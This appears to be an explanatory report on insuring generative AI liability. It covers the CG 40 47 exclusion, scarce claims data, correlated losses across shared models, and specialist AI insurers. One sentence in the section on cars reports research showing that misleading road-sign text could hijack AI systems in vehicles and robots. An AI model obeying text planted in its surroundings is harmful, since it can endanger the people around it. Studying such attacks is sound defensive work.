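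Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less to coverage than to the victim. Coverage A pays for accidental bodily injury, including death, whether the victim's family sues over a defective product or over negligence. If courts broadly treated chatbots as products, insurers would still pay more, because more victims would win. Coverage for psychological harm is less certain. PropertyCasualty360 asks whether the distress alleged in another suit against Character Technologies would count as "bodily injury", and states differ on whether emotional harm alone is enough.

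Character Technologies' insurer might have had other grounds to refuse coverage, such as an endorsement excluding professional services. An ordinary manufacturer usually has no such endorsement for the goods it sells, and it depends on its CGL policy when a product injures a customer. CG 40 47 would remove that coverage for claims like the burn from the AI-written installation guide. The exclusion takes away more coverage for this kind of claim than for any other that Verisk's researchers expected.

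Scoblete's examples of physical harm are less relevant to the generative AI exclusions. Both involved cars with adaptive cruise control. In Britain, a luxury car reportedly accelerated twice to more than 100 mph in a 30 mph zone because its object recognition system misread a road marking. In the United States, a car hit the top of an overturned truck, which the system's developers had not trained it to recognize. These are "edge cases", situations that are rare in or missing from the training data.

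These incidents show that AI can hurt people, but the systems at fault were identifying objects, not generating text or images. Big "I" makes the same distinction between AI that processes data to make decisions and generative AI, which creates new content. As with the factory vision system, it is doubtful that either car produced a "response", so ISO's exclusions may well not apply. Scoblete added that generative AI errors can affect vehicles too, though Carrier Management gives no example.

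If the policyholder owned the car, its CGL policy would normally exclude the crash and leave it to auto insurance. The claim is more likely to involve the carmaker's product liability coverage, and Insurance Journal notes that self-driving technology could move responsibility from drivers to fleet managers or manufacturers. It may also become harder to distinguish recognizing from generating. The same article cites researchers at UC Santa Cruz who found that misleading text on a road sign could hijack AI systems in cars and robots. A car that interprets a sign and chooses an action is much closer to producing a "response" than one that fails to detect a truck.

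## Are AI losses too uncertain or too correlated to insure?

Insurers set most of their prices from past claims. If insurers sold liability coverage to 10,000 cafés last year and paid $1 million in total for customers' falls, the expected cost is $100 per café. An insurer adds its expenses and a profit margin to get the premium. ISO does much of this work for the industry. It collects insurers' records, calculates "loss costs" (the expected cost of claims, before an insurer's own expenses and profit) and files them with state regulators. In 2025 Verisk's statistical database grew to 39 billion records.

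Very few of those records can help an underwriter price coverage for a chatbot. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses with chatbots for a year and receives no claims. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three claims a year per 1,000 businesses. At $1 million per claim, the expected cost could range from almost nothing to $3,000 per business, which is too wide a range to set a premium. Waiting for more data also helps less than it would with cafés, because businesses keep switching to newer AI models and older claims may come from software that nobody uses any more.

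Verisk does not appear to have given scarce loss data as a reason for the exclusions. Lam's remarks about matching premiums to exposures come close but don't mention data, and PropertyCasualty360's explanation of the forms doesn't either. The closest Verisk statement is its general definition of an emerging risk, which includes being "difficult to properly quantify using traditional data". *The Future of Risk*, from the agents' association Big "I", quotes that definition, adds that insurers have little or no cost data for new risks, and draws its own link to the AI exclusions by suggesting that readers "may see why" Verisk wrote them. Lyons and CSIS also argue that insurers lack the loss history to price AI, but neither attributes the argument to Verisk.

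Insurers have worked around missing data before. According to Big "I", when states began to legalize cannabis, insurers looked for the closest risk they already understood and chose jewelry stores, because cannabis shops held a lot of cash and robbers knew it. In Insurance Journal (2013), Graeme Newman of the London firm CFC Underwriting complained that new risks such as cloud computing lacked years of loss data. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

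More claims data would not solve every problem either. An insurer with ten years of chatbot claims would still need to know which customers let their chatbots answer without supervision. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance think tank the Geneva Association, assessed generative AI against Berliner's criteria, a standard nine-part test of whether insurers can cover a risk. The main difficulties were the largest possible loss, the average loss, and "information asymmetry", meaning that a customer knows much more about its own use of AI than the insurer does. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

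### Surveys, incidents and lawsuits

Verisk also runs a very large database of individual insurance claims, but its *ClaimSearch Trends Report* for 2025 has no category for generative AI. The report does count several other new kinds of claim. Those involving self-driving cars rose from around 100 in 2021 to more than 400 in 2025, and those involving e-bikes rose from about 1,000 to just over 4,000. Verisk's analysts found these claims mainly by searching the loss descriptions for related words. That method would miss a burn caused by an AI-written installation guide unless somebody had recorded that AI wrote it.

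Insurers can also badly underestimate potential losses if they judge them by a small number of early claims. The same report counts about 700 claims in 2025 related to PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" found in drinking water. But Verisk has estimated the potential losses from PFAS lawsuits at $123 billion to $165 billion, according to Big "I".

Verisk has published figures on insurers' concern about AI and on AI incidents. *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that in Verisk's survey of insurers in late 2024, 32% were moderately concerned and 23% extremely concerned about product liability claims from generative AI within one to two years. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so these figures don't show that most of the insurers expected such claims, though Musselwhite reads them that way. The survey gives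 no estimate of the number or cost of such claims.

Verisk's finding that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 had a potential insurance impact is similarly loose. The incidents include AI-assisted phishing and simple human error. A potential impact doesn't mean that anyone made a claim, and public reports overrepresent incidents that journalists find interesting. The broker WTW found that AI incidents rose by roughly 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). Some of that growth must come from wider use of AI and more reporting on it.

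Two other findings seem to conflict but could both be right, though neither is enough for a general liability insurer to set premiums. In December 2025 the investment research firm Evercore ISI said there did not appear to be any insurance claims from harmful language model output, whereas insurers had suffered silent cyber losses before they changed their wording. In Gallagher's 2026 survey, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. According to *Gallagher Re* (2026), an article on the trade site Captive.com, the question covered any AI-related loss or claim, a much broader category than Evercore's, and respondents expected AI claims in lines as different as cyber and employment practices. Several respondents may also have been thinking of the same client.

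Lawsuits are easier to count. A report by Gallagher Re (the reinsurance business of the broker Gallagher), MIT and the AI insurance firm Testudo found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) puts the growth at 978% from 2021 to 2025, and 137% in the last year alone. The 978% figure is so large partly because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If it refers to the running total, as CSIS says, the total in 2021 was about 65.

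Patent suits made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright suits 11.2%, and suits over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2%. A CGL policy would pay for very few of the patent and copyright suits. The lawsuit count is therefore a better measure of AI's general legal risk than of the coverage that ISO's forms remove. Testudo, which compiled the data, sells insurance against such lawsuits.

### One flaw, many policies

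An insurer that knew the exact rate of AI claims could still face many of them at once. Gesick raised this possibility for Verisk in 2023, saying that generative AI's risks "could become systemic" because so many companies use it or buy from vendors that do. A single company might also face several kinds of claim at once, under several kinds of policy.

Verisk's May 2026 article in Insurance Journal illustrates the argument with the office AI tool that could read confidential files. Businesses everywhere use the same few language models and office programs, so one flaw could expose thousands of businesses. The article says this might lead to "systemic liability exposure", but it doesn't list general liability among the affected kinds of insurance. The software company has announced a fix, and the article mentions no claims. Neither Gesick nor the 2026 article gives correlated losses as the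 reason for ISO's exclusions.

Gallagher Re's report makes the same argument about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. A hurricane damages one stretch of coast, so an insurer can cover losses in Florida with premiums from Ohio, but a flaw in a popular model can affect customers in every state and industry. Bolivar writes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that insurers' existing methods are poorly suited to modeling this risk.

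Lyons's example of a miscalibrated vision system shows a milder problem. One production line passes a whole run of defective goods, which leads to thousands of identical claims. But all of them are against one manufacturer, and a standard CGL policy already has an aggregate limit on what it will pay for such claims in a policy period. The insurer could lose the whole limit on that customer without losing anything on the others.

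A shared flaw could still lead to claims under several companies' general liability policies. A language model might omit the pressure relief valve from the water heater company's installation guide because its training data covered the subject badly. Other heater companies that asked the same model for a guide might get one with the same omission. Their customers' burns would look like unrelated accidents until somebody compared the guides.

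### A thousand policyholders

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in a given year. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million, whether or not the losses are correlated. Correlation changes the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total is likely to be from $10 million.

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million. In most years the insurer will pay between $7 million and $13 million, which it can plan for. If one shared flaw causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is then $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99.5 million.

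Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Customers use different models for different jobs, some check the output more carefully than others, and a flaw doesn't cause harm every time. The correlation between two customers' losses is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. If every pair of customers has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times what it would be if the losses were independent.

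| How the losses are connected | Standard deviation (expected loss is always $10 million) |
|---|---|
| Independent | $3.1 million |
| Independent, but the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% | $5.9 million |
| Correlation of 0.01 | $10.4 million |
| Correlation of 0.1 | $31.6 million |
| One flaw causes every loss | $99.5 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to detect in claims data, yet it more than triples the standard deviation. The second row shows how scarce data adds to the problem. If an insurer misestimates the rate, the error applies to every customer at once, so it acts like a shared cause of losses.

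Insurers usually make their total losses more predictable by selling more policies. With 100,000 customers and independent losses, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the expected loss to about 3%. If one flaw causes every loss, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the expected loss, however many customers the insurer has. CSIS says no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of many customers depending on the same model.

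Insurers have some experience with failures of shared technology. Insurance Journal reported a preliminary estimate of $581 million in insured losses from a 2025 cloud computing outage in Northern Virginia. Verisk's article uses the outage as an example of business interruption, where companies lose income while their systems are down. Liability claims usually arrive more slowly, because somebody has to suffer harm, find out why and sue.

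### Verisk's interest in correlated losses

Verisk sells a model called Arium for measuring this risk. It starts with a map of how industries trade with each other, then traces how liability for a harmful product or practice might spread through their supply chains. Verisk's *Arium Liability Analytics Platform*, a 2024 sales brochure, advertises a catalog of about 300 known events and more than 15 emerging ones. An insurer can run its own policies through these scenarios to see how many would have to pay.

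The brochure names Gesick as its contact. In December 2024, Gesick urged insurers to develop stronger ways to measure their exposure to liability losses, according to The Insurer's *Verisk’s Gesick* (2024). Verisk earns money when insurers follow this advice, though the advice may still be good.

Verisk's commercial interest doesn't clearly favor exclusions, though, because an insurer that has excluded generative AI from all its policies has little reason to pay for a model of its generative AI losses. The brochure also suggests adding a "risk charge" to premiums to reflect correlation. Verisk is therefore selling Arium on the premise that insurers can measure and price at least some correlated liability, so its sales pitch is weak support for the claim that such losses are uninsurable.

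### Insurers that cover AI

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to *Insuring AI* (2023), a talk to actuaries by Prosiegel, one of its underwriters. Without a claims history to rely on, Munich Re examines the model itself. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the insurer first reviews how the developer built the model, and that the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is.

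In a version sold with the Bermuda insurer Mosaic, the policy states a target, such as detecting 95% of defects, and pays for financial losses if the model misses that target. The maximum is €15 million, according to The Royal Gazette. This works because a defect detector makes many predictions and the insurer can check each one against what happened, so it can learn the error rate without waiting for a lawsuit.

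An error rate is less useful for pricing liability, because an underwriter can't infer from it how many wrong answers will injure somebody or what a jury will award. Munich Re says its AI insurance suits frequent, low-severity events, and contrasts it with traditional policies for catastrophic losses or other people's claims for damages. But it also offers liability coverage for hallucinations and copyright infringement by generative models.

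Armilla, a Toronto company that sells AI liability coverage with backing from Lloyd's of London, evaluates how reliable a customer's model is and how well the customer manages it. In an interview with American Banker, its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, compared these evaluations to the security tests that cyber insurers adopted after questionnaires proved too weak. Armilla's coverage also requires continuing assessments of the model's quality.

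Testudo relies more on court records. It tracks generative AI lawsuits daily and builds pricing models from them. It can review a customer from the outside and, according to Big "I", promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Its first policy covers up to $10 million. Testudo declines AI developers, vendors that sell AI as a service, and companies that modify a foundation model to make their own product. Those are the businesses whose mistakes are most likely to spread to others. But the customers it accepts may still all depend on the same model.

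Testudo's policy is also "claims-made", so it covers claims that people bring while the policy is in force. If lawsuits cost more than expected, Testudo can raise its price at the next renewal or stop selling. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later, so an insurer that sells one may still be paying in 2035 for harm caused by this year's chatbots.

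These companies all have a commercial reason to call AI insurable, and Testudo expects ISO's exclusions to bring it customers. Selling a policy is better evidence than publishing a white paper, because somebody loses money if the price is too low. Lloyd's would bear most of the losses on Testudo's policies. But the policies are too new to prove much. Testudo launched in January 2026, and an insurer would expect a few good years even if a shared flaw were eventually going to cause it large losses.

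CSIS calls the specialist products "boutique" because their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, while AI lawsuits already run into the billions. Those limits are a serious problem for OpenAI, which reportedly has about $300 million of coverage. They matter much less to the water heater company, for which a few million dollars of coverage would probably have been enough.

### Limits, prices and reinsurance

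An insurer wary of AI could cover it with a lower limit. Jia and colleagues report that insurers often extend existing policies to AI in this way, and they recommend starting with small, controlled trials instead of waiting for perfect data. In the example above, a limit of $100,000 per customer would reduce the worst case from $1 billion to $100 million, although the losses would be just as correlated.

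A lower limit leaves two problems. A customer facing a claim from someone badly burned might need far more than $100,000 in coverage. Under a standard CGL policy, the insurer also pays for defense lawyers on top of the limit, so 1,000 small claims could still produce 1,000 large legal bills. An insurer would have to cap defense costs as well, and regulators and customers may object.

Higher prices work well when losses are nearly independent. The insurer in the example might keep about $9 million of extra capital, or three standard deviations, for bad years. If its investors want an 8% return on that money, the cost is roughly $750 per customer, on top of $10,000 in expected claims. At a correlation of 0.01 between losses, that cost rises to about $2,500, which many customers might accept. If one flaw could cause every loss, the insurer would need close to $1 billion, at a cost of about $80,000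 per customer, and hardly anyone would buy the policy.

In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses in six countries, more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more for AI coverage. This shows demand, but 10% of a small firm's premium doesn't pay for much capital. Businesses that used generative AI heavily or had already experienced serious problems with it tended to be more interested. If mostly those businesses buy the coverage, the insurer has to raise its price again, and more of the careful customers leave.

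Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, can spread a loss that is too big for one company. It works best when different insurers have large losses in different years. A reinsurer that covers fifty insurers whose customers all use the same model has taken on the same risk fifty times. Reinsurance could probably handle the middle rows of the table much as it handles hurricanes, by capping what each reinsurer pays and charging for the uncertainty, but it can't eliminate the risk in the last row.

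For losses on that scale, CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, with private insurers paying first and the government covering part of an extreme loss. The United States already has similar arrangements for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

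A general liability insurer with ordinary customers doesn't face that whole risk, because each policy has its own limit and already excludes many kinds of AI claim. Its worst plausible year would bring many moderate claims, and it could probably manage most such years with some mix of lower limits, higher premiums and reinsurance. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, has called for a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions. All of these alternatives require an insurer to estimate how its customers use AI and how many depend on the same model. CG 40 47 doesn't require those estimates, so it is the easiest option for an insurer that would rather not make them.
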